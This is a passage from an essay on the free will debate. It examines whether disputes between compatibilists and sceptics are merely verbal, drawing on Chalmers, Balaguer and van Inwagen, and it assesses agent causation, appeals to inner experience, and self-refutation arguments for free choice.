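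But those cases all involve something unusual, whereas the two sides disagree about a healthy adult in a deterministic world. The compatibilist's definition always allows that such a person may be free, so the compatibilist doesn't accept him as a counterexample and would never revise the definition because of him. Whether this is stubbornness depends partly on what ordinary speakers mean by "free will" and partly on what they want it for. Someone who wants to know whether Tom could deserve eternal punishment has reason to think that Frankfurt and Fischer have answered a different question. Tom's friends, deciding whether to be angry with him over a wallet, may find that a definition like Fischer's answers their whole question.

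## Whether the disagreement is only about a word

A compatibilist and a sceptic can agree about everything that happened in the taxi. Both may accept that Tom's upbringing, debts and brain state led him to keep the wallet, that nobody forced him, and that he would have handed it over if the driver had been watching. If one then calls the choice free and the other calls it unfree, they may disagree only about the word. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to find out.

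### The squirrel and the banned word

Chalmers begins with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping it between them. Onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James said the answer depends on what they mean by "goes round". The man is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he goes round it. But he is never behind it, because it faces the trunk the whole time, so in another sense he doesn't. Once the onlookers see this, they have nothing left to argue about.

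Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. This can happen even when they use the expression with the same meaning. Suppose all the onlookers intend "go round" in whatever sense other English speakers give it, and English speakers give it only one. Then they all mean the same thing, and some of them are mistaken about English. Their dispute is still verbal, since they agree about how the man and the squirrel moved. People can also agree only in words, as when a libertarian and a follower of Hume both say that people have free will but believe quite different things about people.

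It is often hard to say what a word means, so Chalmers's test does not require anyone to define it. It has three steps:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would lead reasonable people to settle the original one.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was, with one exception.

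Suppose two of Tom's friends are arguing about whether he is a thief, and they have to continue without using the word. If one says that Tom knew the wallet was somebody else's and the other says that he mistook it for his own, they disagree about Tom. But if they agree about what he knew, what he did and how people should treat him, and differ only because one of them uses "thief" only for pickpockets, they disagree about the word. They could still argue about whether most people would call Tom a thief, but Chalmers doesn't count disagreements like this as part of the original dispute, because they bear on it only by settling what the word means.

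### Two numbered freedoms

When people disagree about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each answer its own numbered term. He does this for freedom:

- freedom₁ is the ability to do what one wants.
- freedom₂ is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices.

Nobody can object that these definitions are wrong, because the terms are new. A compatibilist who accepts Galen Strawson's regress argument can agree with a sceptic that Tom had freedom₁ in the taxi and that nobody has ever had freedom₂. The two can then see whether they still disagree about anything.

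Chalmers thinks some pairs of philosophers may disagree only about the term "free will", and he gives Smart and Pereboom as an example. Smart was a compatibilist, and Pereboom denies that people have free will. But Smart defended praise and punishment for their effects on conduct, and wanted people to stop judging one another in any deeper sense. Pereboom also rejects basic desert but accepts measures that protect or improve people. Both would deny that Tom deserves to suffer for keeping the wallet if his suffering does no good, and both would agree that his friends may scold him so that he returns the next one. They may disagree about how much good scolding does, but that is not a dispute about free will.

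Chalmers uses P. F. Strawson and his son Galen as an example of a real disagreement. In a lecture published in 1962, P. F. Strawson argued that resentment and gratitude are part of any ordinary human relationship, and that we would have no reason to abandon them if determinism were true. According to *Why the Free Will Debate Never Ends* in The Philosophers' Magazine, he offered the lecture as a step towards reconciliation and did not expect it to end the dispute. Galen thinks that nobody is truly responsible for anything. Without using the term "free will", they can still disagree about whether Tom deserves his friends' resentment.

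Chalmers says that we may have to repeat the test on "moral responsibility", and doing so narrows the gap between Galen Strawson and his father, P. F. Strawson. Galen means the kind of responsibility that could justify eternal torment, and his father could agree that nobody has it. But they could still disagree about whether it is fair to resent Tom, so their dispute is at least partly about something other than words.

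The test therefore cannot show that the whole debate between compatibilists and incompatibilists is only about a word, or that none of it is. It has to be applied to particular people. Ines and Paul could find that they did not disagree once they saw that both wanted Tom to return the wallet and neither wanted him to suffer.

Some people will feel that the test leaves out the main question, which is whether freedom₁ or freedom₂ is *really* free will. Chalmers replies that this may be a question about how most people use the phrase, which surveys could answer, or about which freedom is more valuable, which people can discuss using the numbered terms. He can't see what else could depend on the answer. That seems right, but people who argue about free will have seldom settled which freedom is more valuable.

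### When the words run out

Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about whether a certain lie was right. They agree about who said what and what resulted. If we ban "right", they will argue about whether the speaker *ought* to have lied. If we ban "ought" and every other moral word, they can't state their disagreement at all, so by the rule it would count as verbal.

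Chalmers thinks people can have a real disagreement even when they have no more basic terms in which to restate it. He calls a concept bedrock if it is involved in such a disagreement. Consciousness may be an example, since two people could know everything about a mouse's brain and behaviour and still disagree about whether it has experiences. The concept of a car is not bedrock. If two people agree about an object's wheels, engine, history and use, and disagree only about whether it is a car, they are arguing about a word.

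Chalmers allows that some philosophers may regard freedom itself as bedrock. If they are right, nobody can explain "free" in simpler words, as Ruth asks, and the lack of a definition is no more embarrassing than the lack of one for "ought". More often, he thinks, disputes about free will rest on another concept that may be bedrock. For Smart and Pereboom it is moral responsibility, and for Fischer and van Inwagen it is what a person could have done. He has no foolproof way of telling which concepts are bedrock, but he suggests that a concept may be if philosophers keep using it to analyse other concepts and fail to analyse it, or if nobody can find a further disagreement beneath the disputes about it. These signs can mislead, and he thinks people can rarely make a plausible claim that a concept is bedrock.

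Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, objects that philosophers can claim the exception too easily, because they usually argue about fundamental notions and so can nearly always say that they have reached bedrock. He uses an example that Chalmers gave elsewhere, in which two apples lie on a bare table. Humans say that there are two objects on it, and Martians say three, because they count the pair of apples as an object too. The two species could agree to speak of human-objects and Martian-objects, but they might still disagree about how many objects there *really* are. Cohnitz thinks they would still be talking past each other, because each species has its own basic concept of existence. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement.

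Something similar could be true of free will. Cohnitz discusses an example from Jeffrey Goodman in which Greta, a libertarian, and Hanna, who follows Ayer, consider whether a kleptomaniac steals freely. Each thinks the case supports her own theory. Cohnitz advises them to distinguish senses of "acting freely" and see whether the dispute goes away. If they still disagree about what the kleptomaniac deserves, they may have a real moral disagreement, or they may have different concepts of desert.

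Chalmers's test is therefore more reliable when a disagreement disappears than when what remains can only be stated with words like "deserve". Responding to the same cases in the same way is one sign that two people share a concept. Most people on both sides excuse small children and hesitate to blame a man whose greed a neuroscientist implanted an hour ago. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they disagree about what people deserve and not about what "deserve" means.

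### A new planet

In *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, Mark Balaguer divides the question "Do people have free will?" into two. The first, "What is free will?", is about the correct definition of a term. The second, "Which kinds of freedom do people have?", is about whether they have the freedom Hume described, the freedom Frankfurt described, the undetermined freedom libertarians describe, and so on. If we could answer both, we would know whether people have free will, but Balaguer thinks we would learn about people only from the answer to the second.

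Balaguer compares this with a dispute about planets. In his example, astronomers have discovered an object called Wilma orbiting the sun beyond Pluto, and they know its size, its orbit and what it is made of. Two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, have rival theories of what people mean by "planet", and Wilma is a planet on Carstairs's theory but not on Caruthers's. So whether "There is a tenth planet" is true, counting Pluto as the ninth, depends on which linguist is right. But the linguists' dispute is about English, and the astronomers can study the solar system without settling it. Similarly, Pluto itself did not change in 2006 when the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded it.

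Balaguer then supposes that nobody has found Wilma yet, but an astronomer has proposed its existence to explain irregularities in Pluto's orbit. Caruthers, who has no idea whether Wilma exists, announces that there is no tenth planet because Wilma would not be a planet even if it did exist. His answer would disappoint anyone who wanted to know about the solar system, and Balaguer thinks that a philosopher who proves that people have free will by defending Hume's definition should disappoint us in the same way.

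The argument also holds if the correct definition is the one that matches the freedom people actually exercise when they choose, rather than whatever ordinary speakers mean. We would then have to find out which freedom that is before we could know the definition, so the definition couldn't help us find out.

Balaguer applies the same reasoning to whether free will is compatible with determinism. He thinks the answer is usually obvious once someone says exactly which freedom she means. Hume's freedom is compatible with determinism, and a freedom defined as requiring undetermined choices is not. Someone could therefore hold both that compatibilism is true, because "free will" means Hume's kind of freedom, and that people have the undetermined kind. Balaguer thinks this reasoning covers even the consequence argument, which he says is clearly sound if we read "has a choice about" as incompatibilists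 do and clearly unsound if we read it as compatibilists do.

Michael McKenna objected that it is a real question whether most of the freedoms compatibilists describe are compatible with determinism. Balaguer (2012), in *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane*, concedes that the answer is not always obvious, but maintains that when it isn't, some term in the definition, such as "the ability to do otherwise", is still unclear. He adds that he would not mind if somebody found a precise definition whose consequences were hard to work out, since that would be a new question about a kind of freedom and not about the phrase "free will".

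### Some definition, but not the right one

The obvious objection to Balaguer, and the one usually made by people who demand a definition, is that we won't know what we are looking for until we know what free will is. Balaguer thinks there is truth in this, but that we can get round it by introducing new terms and defining them. Someone who wants to know what lies beyond Pluto can describe an object of a certain size in a certain orbit and look for it without using the word "planet". Similarly, someone who wants to know about human choices can stipulate several kinds of freedom and investigate each. Balaguer recommends listing all the kinds we might care about and asking of each whether people have it, whether it is compatible with determinism, whether responsibility requires it, and whether it is worth wanting.

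We can do this for Tom. To find out whether he had freedom₁, we would ask whether anyone was threatening him and whether he could reach the driver. To find out whether he had Fischer's kind, we would ask whether he would have returned the wallet if it had been a friend's. To find out whether he made a torn decision that nothing determined, we would need to know far more about his brain than anyone can measure. We don't have to settle one of these questions before investigating another, or first decide which freedom deserves the name.

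Ruth may therefore ask Ines what she means by saying that Tom has free will, but she has no right to insist that Ines prove this meaning is correct before they look at the evidence. The hearer who learned nothing from result E did not know which reading of "free will" the speaker had in mind. She could still have recorded one conclusion for reading A and another for reading B, without choosing between the readings.

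But a stipulated freedom may not be worth arguing about. Suppose we define freedom₃ as having a pulse. Everyone alive has freedom₃, but no one cares whether they have it. Balaguer says that libertarians cannot define their terms in "ridiculously weak ways" and then claim victory, and that the freedom they describe has to be worth wanting. To decide which freedoms are worth investigating, we need some idea of what worried people when they first asked whether they had free will. This is much less than a definition, but we have to get it from the old term. If Ines and Paul forgot that term altogether, they would have no reason to prefer freedom₂ to freedom₃.

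The compatibility question may also be harder to avoid than Balaguer thinks. Joseph Keim Campbell (2010), who is not Schlick's critic, makes this criticism in a review of Balaguer's book *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem*. Balaguer argues that people have less control over a torn decision if something outside their reasons determines it. But he also describes Brandy, who is choosing between salmon, mushrooms and beef for dinner. She strongly prefers beef, her preferences determine her choice, and Balaguer says she controls it. Campbell thinks anyone who says this is already a compatibilist.

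Balaguer can reply by numbering "control" as well. In answer to Pereboom, he distinguishes a kind of control that requires agent causation from a kind that doesn't, and says that which one is real control is just another question about a word. This is consistent, but when he says that one kind of control is *worth wanting*, he makes a claim about value, and he doesn't number kinds of value.

### One ability and an ordinary word

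Van Inwagen thinks numbered freedoms misrepresent the debate. Campbell calls him a monist, someone who holds that compatibilists and incompatibilists all mean the same thing by "free will". For van Inwagen, free will is the ability to take more than one course when deciding what to do. Compatibilists think a person in a deterministic world could have this ability, and incompatibilists deny it.

Phrases such as "libertarian free will" and "compatibilist free will" suggest that there are two abilities, and that someone might have one without the other. Before 1978, climbers disagreed about whether anyone could climb Everest without bottled oxygen. They were not talking about two kinds of climbing, and it would have been confusing to say that some of them believed in "oxygen-dependent climbing".

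Van Inwagen returned to the subject in a 2015 lecture, which was the basis for a chapter in Jansen and Näger's *Peter van Inwagen* (2018). He says that these phrases make no sense, but admits that philosophers no longer share a meaning for "free will". From about 1965 to 1985, nearly all analytic philosophers who wrote in English used the term to mean the ability to do otherwise. Since then, some have defined free will as whatever alternatives responsibility requires, and others as being the ultimate source of one's acts.

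He concludes that "free will" is a technical term that means whatever a given author says it means. To show how silly it is to argue about the correct meaning of such a term, he imagines three philosophers arguing over "realism". One says it is the view that universals such as redness exist, another that truth does not depend on minds or cultures, and the third that there is a material world outside our perceptions. The first two accuse each other of being confused about what realism is, and the third says they both are.

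So far van Inwagen agrees with Balaguer. But he restates in ordinary words what he takes to be the real problem, rather than investigating many kinds of freedom. He starts with two theses.

Thesis One is that, at least sometimes, when a person is trying to decide between incompatible courses of action, she is able to follow either one. Sally, for example, has places at Juilliard to study piano and at Harvard to study law, and spends January deciding between them. If she is able to accept either place, Thesis One is true.

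Thesis Two is that if anyone is ever to blame for harm caused by their decision, Thesis One must be true. Suppose Professor Lustig agrees to give a student top marks in moral philosophy in return for sex. He loses his job, and his family falls into serious need. If their need is his fault, then by Thesis Two, people are sometimes able to follow each of the courses of action they are considering.

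The consequence argument seems to show that Thesis One is false if determinism is true, and the *Mind* argument seems to show that it is false if determinism is false. There also seem to be unanswerable arguments for Thesis Two. But if Thesis One is false and Thesis Two is true, nothing is ever anybody's fault, which is very hard to believe. So either one of the arguments contains a mistake, or nothing is ever anybody's fault. Van Inwagen calls this the Culpability Problem and says it is too hard for him. He states it without using "free", "could have done otherwise" or "moral responsibility". In effect, he follows Chalmers's recommendation to ban the disputed words, and the problem remains.

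The same test applies to "able". Van Inwagen recognizes that the word has several senses. A pianist stranded on an island with no piano is able to play in one sense but not in another. Van Inwagen uses promises to explain the sense he means. Tim is in a position to promise Alice a lift to work tomorrow only if he believes he is able to give her one. In this sense the stranded pianist is not able to play this evening, since he is in no position to promise a recital.

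This rules out the pianist, but it doesn't settle the dispute with compatibilists. Before Tim promises, he should think about his car and his alarm clock, but nobody would expect him to think about determinism. A compatibilist will say that this is the ability she has meant all along. Van Inwagen can reply that Tim may have overlooked something, and that the consequence argument shows what.

Suppose the two sides agree that Lustig was able₁ to refuse if he would have refused in some suitably similar situation, and able₂ to refuse if he could have done so with the whole past and the laws of nature held fixed. If his choice was determined, both sides can accept that he was able₁ to refuse but not able₂. Balaguer would say that they now agree about Lustig. Van Inwagen, who thinks "able" was already clear without these definitions, would say that they have left out whether he was able to refuse.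 Either way, they can still disagree about whether the harm was Lustig's fault, and distinguishing more senses of "able" won't settle that.

### Choosing a meaning because of what depends on it

Balaguer extends his numbering to responsibility. He imagines that we know people are Hume-responsible, which requires only Hume's freedom, but not libertarian-responsible. He says that if we didn't know which of these was moral responsibility, we would be ignorant about moral responsibility but not about people. Asking which kind it would be fair to hold people to doesn't help, because each has its own kind of fairness, and asking which is *really* fair is asking about the ordinary meaning of "fair".

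This is the weakest part of Balaguer's argument. However many kinds of responsibility and fairness we distinguish, a judge still has to send the offender to prison or let him go. She is asking what she ought to do, and if Chalmers is right that "ought" is a bedrock concept, her question is not about a word. Balaguer claims only that answering such questions doesn't show how people make decisions, and he says the questions may be extremely important. So his argument shows that we can study human choices without the correct definition of free will, but it leaves open whether anything of substance depends on which kind of freedom we take blame to require.

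Saul Smilansky (2025), in *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, thinks the compatibility question is mostly ethical. He assumes that nobody has the freedom libertarians describe, and considers a man choosing between schnitzel and spaghetti for lunch. Compatibilists and sceptics agree that the man has a choice and would have spaghetti if he preferred it. They also agree that he would choose schnitzel every time if everything about him and the world were exactly the same. They differ only about how demanding the standard for freedom and responsibility should be.

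Smilansky thinks that both sides are partly right. It would be monstrous to punish a one-year-old for waking his parents in the night because he wants milk, but reasonable to punish a seventeen-year-old for it. The teenager has much more control, and still would if determinism were true. Smilansky thinks this is enough to make some blame fair, and that respecting people requires us to take their choices seriously. But he also accepts the sceptic's point that people have no ultimate control over what they are like, and that this matters morally. One reviewer called his position "double-think". That seems unfair, since a judge could accept both points and give a shorter sentence because of the second. It is less clear how she would decide how much to shorten it.

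The two sides agree about the facts only because Smilansky has set libertarians aside. Someone who thinks the man could have had spaghetti even if the whole past had been the same disagrees with both sides about what happened at lunch, and no moral argument will show whether she is right.

According to Chalmers, morality could also affect the choice when we ask what a word *ought* to mean, a topic the American philosopher Charles Peirce called the ethics of terminology. Someone might argue that "free will" helps people distinguish willing acts from forced ones, so we should use it for freedom₁, which people have. Someone else might argue that the phrase encourages people to punish for retribution, so we should use it for freedom₂ and say that nobody has it. These two could agree about everything people can do and deserve, but disagree about how the phrase affects those who hear it, which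 is partly a matter for psychologists.

These effects matter because listeners can mistake one meaning of "free will" for another. Suppose an expert witness tells a jury that Tom has free will, meaning freedom₁, and a juror takes her to mean freedom₂. The juror may conclude that Tom deserves to suffer because he is the ultimate origin of his own greed, although the witness never said so and may not believe it. Choosing a better meaning for the phrase could prevent this mistake, but it could not change what Tom deserves.

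## Positions that start from different axioms

Ines might refuse to give Ruth a definition. She could say that everybody knows what choosing is, that no simpler words will explain it, and that people have to take it for granted before they can argue about anything. Several philosophers have treated free will in roughly this way.

A hypothesis is a claim people put forward to explain evidence and will give up if the evidence counts against it. An axiom is a claim they accept without proof and use to prove other things. A primitive is a term they use without defining it. Somebody can leave "free" undefined and still look for evidence that people are free, or define it in detail and then accept without proof that they are. So Ruth's request for a definition is separate from a request for evidence, and most of these philosophers can answer one better than the other.

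### The person as a cause

Tom kept the wallet, so in an ordinary sense Tom caused it to stay in his pocket. Most philosophers think this is shorthand for saying that an event caused it, such as his wanting the money or something that happened in his brain. In the same way, when a brick breaks a window, the cause is the brick's hitting the glass. Van Inwagen, who calls this the orthodox view, treats "Stalin caused the deaths of millions" similarly. Strictly speaking, certain actions of Stalin's caused the deaths. Defenders of agent causation hold that when a choice is free, the person himself causes it, and that this does not consist in one event causing another.

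Thomas Reid held a view of this kind in the eighteenth century. He thought people get their idea of a cause from their own power to act, so he found it natural to call a person a cause. Roderick Chisholm revived the view in the 1960s, using an example from Aristotle in which a staff moves a stone, a hand moves the staff, and a man moves the hand. Chisholm thought the man, when he acts, is "a prime mover unmoved". Timothy O'Connor is a leading defender of the view today.

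If they are right, the argument that every choice is either determined or random leaves out a case. A choice that a person causes is undetermined, since no earlier event made it inevitable, but it is not random in the sense of being uncontrolled. Tom would also literally be the origin of his choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, a person is a substance, meaning a thing that lasts through time, and only events can be effects. So Tom's birth would have causes, but Tom himself could not have one.

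One of two standard objections that van Inwagen reports is that we seem to add nothing to "Jane decided to speak" when we say that Jane caused her decision. Defenders reply that they can't say what it adds, but that nobody can say what causation by events adds either. If a glass falls and then breaks, what do we add by saying that the fall caused the breaking? Philosophers have argued about this since Hume, but few of them deny that falls break glasses.

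The reply is fair about definitions, but people can recognize causation between events without defining it. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tony, who goes to the store for a chocolate cake because his wife asked him to. If she hadn't asked, he wouldn't have gone, and if she had asked for carrot cake, he would have bought that. Her request also made the trip more likely. People who disagree about what causation is can still use these signs to agree that the request caused the trip. Agent causation also lacks an agreed definition, but it has no such signs we can check. Randolph Clarke, who defends a version of it, concedes that no observation could distinguish it from mere indeterminism.

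The other objection is that Jane's causing her decision seems to be an event too, and nothing determined it. If that event wasn't up to her, neither was the decision. The standard reply is that she also caused her causing of the decision, and caused her causing of *that*, and so on forever, without having to be aware of it. Galen Strawson's regress needs an endless series of earlier choices, which nobody lives long enough to make. In this one, nothing has to come earlier, just as "snow is white" being true makes it true that it is true, and so on, without taking any time. But if we don't understand how causing the decision gives Jane control over it, the rest of the series won't help, so the second objection leads back to the first.

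Agent causation also makes it harder to see what Tom's reasons had to do with his choice. O'Connor answers that the person causes an intention that refers to the reason, such as the intention to keep the wallet in order to have the money. The encyclopedia compares this with a brush fire. If a drought explains why lightning started the fire, that is because of what the drought did to the brush beforehand, and it would be strange if the explanation depended on a feature of the fire. Clarke instead allows reasons to be causes. Leo's reasons for telling the truth cause his decision without making it inevitable, and he makes the decision only if he also causes it himself. This gives reasons their usual role, but it doesn't remove the luck objection, since Leo might have caused the opposite decision with everything beforehand the same.

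Some recent philosophers think agent causation is not exceptional, because things are causes everywhere in nature, as when water dissolves sugar. But an electron is a thing too, and if nothing determines what it does, it would be the undetermined cause of its own behaviour just as Tom is. The encyclopedia suggests that the difference may be that Tom acts for a purpose. That seems right, but compatibilists can also say that Tom acts for a purpose.

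### The view from inside

C. A. Campbell, who criticized Schlick, thought that philosophers had missed free will because they looked for it from the outside. In *Has the Self “Free Will”?* (1957), one of his Gifford Lectures, he agrees with Ruth that the definition should come first, and he praises C. D. Broad for a lecture that spends forty-three pages setting out the problem and seven solving it. For Campbell, free will belongs to inner acts of choice. The person must be the sole author of the act and must have been unconditionally able to choose otherwise. He thinks people have this freedom only when they decide whether to make the effort to do their duty against their strongest desire.

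Suppose Tom knew he ought to hand over the wallet but wanted the money more. Campbell thinks Tom could not help believing, at that moment, that he could either make the effort to do what he ought or withhold it. Tom also could not think that his character would settle the matter, because his strongest desire expressed his character as it then was, and he was deciding whether to oppose that desire. Arguments for determinism might convince him in a library, but not while he was holding the wallet. Campbell sees no reason to give up the belief we need in practice for the one that convinces us in theory.

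Campbell uses this to answer the charge that a free act is unintelligible. He agrees that nobody could infer a free act from what came before it, since this is what he means by a free act. If the charge is that the words have no meaning, he replies that anyone who has resisted a temptation knows from inner experience what it is like to act against their own character. He says that people who insist an act must be due to either necessity or chance have overlooked "creative activity", in which "nothing determines the act save the agent's doing of it".

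Campbell counts this experience as important evidence, but thinks other considerations could outweigh it. In *A Reply to Mr. Nowell-Smith*, an appendix to the published lectures, he says that introspection reveals only a belief that one is acting without being caused to, and that this belief may be an illusion.

The feeling of being free is weaker evidence than he thought. *Arguments for Free Choice* (Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen, 1976), a chapter of a book that defends free choice, collects others' replies to appeals to this feeling. Spinoza said that people think they are free because they are aware of their desires but not of what caused them. John Stuart Mill said that we feel only that we could have chosen otherwise *if we had preferred to*. Nicolai Hartmann, who believed in free will, allowed that the feeling could be a universal illusion that evolved because it was useful.

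The feeling that both options are open is weak evidence for Campbell's freedom. People would almost certainly feel this if they had that freedom, but they would probably feel it even if determinism were true, because both options look open to someone who doesn't yet know what she will decide, whatever is happening in her brain. The likelihood ratio is therefore not much above 1. Campbell's claim that Tom's character can't settle whether he opposes his strongest desire is also doubtful, because conscientiousness is as much a part of a person's character as greed, and how much of it Tom has may settle whether he makes the effort.

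Still, Campbell's experience counts somewhat against the charge that "free will" is meaningless. To be wrong about whether their choices are open, people must have some idea of what an open choice would be.

### Starting from duty

Kant thought that theoretical reasoning can neither prove nor disprove that we are free. He called freedom a postulate of practical reason, something we have to accept because morality requires it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he imagines a man whose prince threatens to execute him unless he gives false testimony against an honourable person. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he will admit without hesitation that he *could*, because he knows that he ought to.

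Determinists can answer that "ought" has several uses, and Boyle and colleagues give examples that involve no choice. We say that roses ought to bloom in the spring, and Broad remarked that a fountain pen ought not to be constantly making blots. A determinist could say that Tom ought to have returned the wallet in a similar sense. Tom fell short of a standard for people, though unlike the pen, he can know the standard and want to meet it. Kant would say that duty demands more than this. The determinist can then deny that anybody has duties of Kant's kind, so an argument that assumes such duties can't prove him wrong.

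William James saw that the two sides start from different assumptions. Defenders of free will start from the moral postulate that what ought to be can be, while determinists start from the scientific postulate that the world is one unbroken fact. He thought only a choice could settle the matter, and wrote that "Freedom's first deed should be to affirm itself."

Bernáth and Paár's *Responsibility First* (2022) offers a newer argument of this type. Their opponent is an agnostic who says that we lack good evidence that anyone is morally responsible, and that we should suspend beliefs we can't justify. They accept his claim about the evidence for the sake of argument, but question his use of "should".

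Bernáth and Paár borrow an example from Wittgenstein. If you tell a man that he plays tennis badly, he can say that he knows and doesn't want to play any better, and that is all right. If you tell him that he has behaved like a beast by lying, he can't dismiss the criticism that way. They say that the liar violated a strong obligation, the kind that a person must try with all her strength to fulfil and should feel remorse for violating. Weak obligations, like the tennis player's, become this serious only when they are suitably connected to strong ones. On the Responsibility First View, all moral obligations are strong and all others are weak, and to be morally responsible *is* to meet all the conditions for having moral obligations.

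Suppose Ines reasonably accepts this view, and the agnostic tells her that she ought to suspend her belief in responsibility. If nobody is responsible, she has no strong obligations and can ignore him, as the tennis player ignored his critic. If she may not ignore his demand, she has a strong obligation, so she is responsible and her belief is true. Either way, she does not have to give up the belief. If free will is the control that responsibility requires, she can also keep her belief in free will.

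Bernáth and Paár claim only that this makes the belief rational for people who rationally hold their view, and they recognize that it may cover only Ines's responsibility and not Tom's. Even so, the argument allows too much. They say Ines may also believe that she meets any further conditions responsibility turns out to have, however demanding. Pereboom thinks these include agent causation, together with either breaches of the laws of nature or an inexplicable match between free choices and the statistics of physics. If he is right, Ines could believe all of this without looking at any physics. It seems more reasonable to doubt a view about duty that allows this than to accept the result. The argument also lets Ines ignore a demand for evidence without giving her any, and it gives her no reason to believe in free will if she doesn't already.

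### Arguing against free choice

Other philosophers think that anyone who argues against free will has to rely on it. *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* (Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen, 1972) examines James Jordan's version of this argument. Jordan argued that if determinism is true, causes with no assured connection to the truth determine what everyone believes, so nobody, including the determinist, could tell whether a belief was correct.

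Adolf Grünbaum replied that one of those causes may be a person's awareness of the evidence. If seeing rain at the window causes you to believe that it is raining, your belief is no less reasonable for being caused, and you would have less reason to trust it if nothing had caused it. A. J. Ayer pointed out that a calculating machine works by causes and also follows the laws of arithmetic. Boyle and colleagues believe in free choice but consider these objections decisive.

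They then developed an argument of their own, which Boyle and colleagues, in *Free Choice Established*, give at length in their 1976 book. A simplified version runs as follows:

1. Someone who argues that nobody can choose freely claims that it is more reasonable to accept this than to deny it.
2. This claim relies on a norm of rationality, such as a rule about which explanations to prefer.
3. The norm tells people to accept one of two views that are both coherent and both open to them, whatever their other purposes may be.
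4. A norm of this kind applies only to people who are able to follow it and able not to, which means that they can choose freely.
5. So if the norm applies, the claim that nobody can choose freely is false.
6. If the norm doesn't apply, nobody can have rational grounds for making the claim.

The first possibility resembles an example in Bartlett's (1979) review of *Free Choice*. If someone says "I don't speak any English" in English, saying it makes it false. Under the second possibility, the claim could be true even though nobody could rationally affirm it. Boyle and colleagues accept this, and compare it to the position of Christians who think that God exists but that nobody can know it. They conclude that the denial of free choice is either false or self-defeating. To argue that free choice is real, they add that people find themselves subject to such norms whenever they reason, and that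 this experience supports free choice about as strongly as ordinary experience supports the existence of an external world.

The argument is weakest at its fourth step. Suppose Paul reads a timetable and concludes that the last train leaves at eleven. Given what he has read, he may be unable to believe anything else, but he has still followed the evidence as he ought to. A norm of rationality seems to require people whose thinking responds to reasons, and Fischer's account allows for such people in a deterministic world. Boyle and colleagues come close to admitting this when they say that, if it is rational to affirm one view, the other is not open to a person committed to the rational pursuit of truth. If so, the best reasoners don't have the two open alternatives that the argument requires.

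According to the abstract of *Incommensurable Goods, Alternative Possibilities, and the Self-Refutation of the Self-Refutation of Determinism* (2005), Boyle later held that a choice is genuinely free only between options whose goodness has no common measure. This makes the difficulty worse, because a career in law and a career in music may be good in ways that nobody can compare, but people can compare how well the evidence supports two theories that both aim at the truth.

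Huemer argues in *Free Will and Determinism* that determinism is false. He starts from the premises that we should believe only what is true and that we can do whatever we should do. If determinism is true, people can do only what they actually do, so they believe only what is true. Huemer believes that he has free will, so if determinism is true, he has free will. But his definition of free will is incompatible with determinism, so determinism must be false.

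Some critics say that Huemer's argument begs the question, because a determinist would deny that anyone should do anything. Huemer replies that anyone who rejects an argument's conclusion can reject one of its premises, and that this doesn't show a flaw in the argument. This is a good reply, but a better objection is that even someone with free will can't believe only what is true, since everybody makes honest mistakes. So "we should believe only what is true" must state an ideal, like the rule that pens should not blot, and an ideal doesn't imply that anybody can live up to it.

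The novelist Ayn Rand and her follower Leonard Peikoff make the boldest claim of this kind. In *Free Will Is Self Evident* (2014), a passage from Peikoff's writing, the basic choice is whether to think. If you read something that makes you uneasy, you can follow the point or push it out of your mind, and he says you know directly that you make such choices. Peikoff calls volition a self-evident axiom that, he says, even its opponents have to accept. Rand applied the same idea to Aristotle in a remark quoted at the start of Lennox's chapter (2026), in *Axioms and Their Validation in Aristotle and Ayn Rand*, where she says that his enemies have used him, "like an axiom", while denying him.

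Peikoff, in *Volition as Axiomatic*, argues that if outside or inner forces determined a man's thinking, he would have to accept whatever ideas they produced in him. In *The Validation of Free Will*, a repost of his text, he adds that a determinist who claims to *know* that determinism is true is claiming to control his own mind, and so assumes what he denies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* observes that Rand's essays make little attempt to consider objections, and Peikoff's argument faces an obvious one. Someone who denies that consciousness exists is conscious while denying it, so he is wrong. Someone who denies free will while arguing about it must be able to notice evidence, check his reasoning and change his mind. If "volition" means only that, he has it, but a compatibilist will say he could have it in a deterministic world. If it also means that nothing determined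 what he would conclude, he doesn't rely on it when he argues, any more than Ayer's machine relies on it when it adds. Peikoff's argument seems to work only if "control" has the first meaning in the premise and the second in the conclusion.

### The smallest mystery

Van Inwagen thinks that every position on free will leads to a mystery. Compatibilists have to reject the principle that if nobody can do anything about a fact, or about its leading to a second fact, then nobody can do anything about the second. Libertarians have to say that an undetermined outcome can be up to somebody, and he admits that he has "no shadow of an understanding" of how. He thinks that appealing to agent causation would only explain one mystery by another. Sceptics have to believe that nobody ever has more than one course open, which van Inwagen can't believe about himself. If God told him that he had no free will,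 he would take it as proof that he didn't understand the world at all. He accepts the libertarian's mystery because he thinks it is the smallest, without claiming that free will is self-evident or that denying it is self-refuting, and he allows that others may judge differently.

Van Inwagen defines free will as the ability to take more than one course, but he has no explanation of how anybody could have this ability. Lacking an explanation isn't always a reason for disbelief. In the nineteenth century nobody could explain how the sun had kept shining for as long as geologists thought the earth had existed, since no known fuel would have lasted that long, but people still believed that it shone because they could see it. Van Inwagen can't point to free will in the same way. He says evolution would have forced belief in free will on us whether or not it was true, so his inability to give up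 the belief is poor evidence.

Van Inwagen also warns against trusting what seems obvious. If a fly moves forward at 30 kilometres an hour inside an aeroplane flying at 800, it seems beyond doubt that the fly moves at exactly 830 relative to the ground. According to Einstein's theory, it moves about 17 billionths of a metre an hour slower. He uses this to show that even the principle compatibilists reject could turn out to be false. But physicists gave up simple addition because another formula fitted the measurements better. Nobody has a comparable replacement for any of van Inwagen's three options, so his ranking rests on how strange each one seems to him.

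### What an axiom can do

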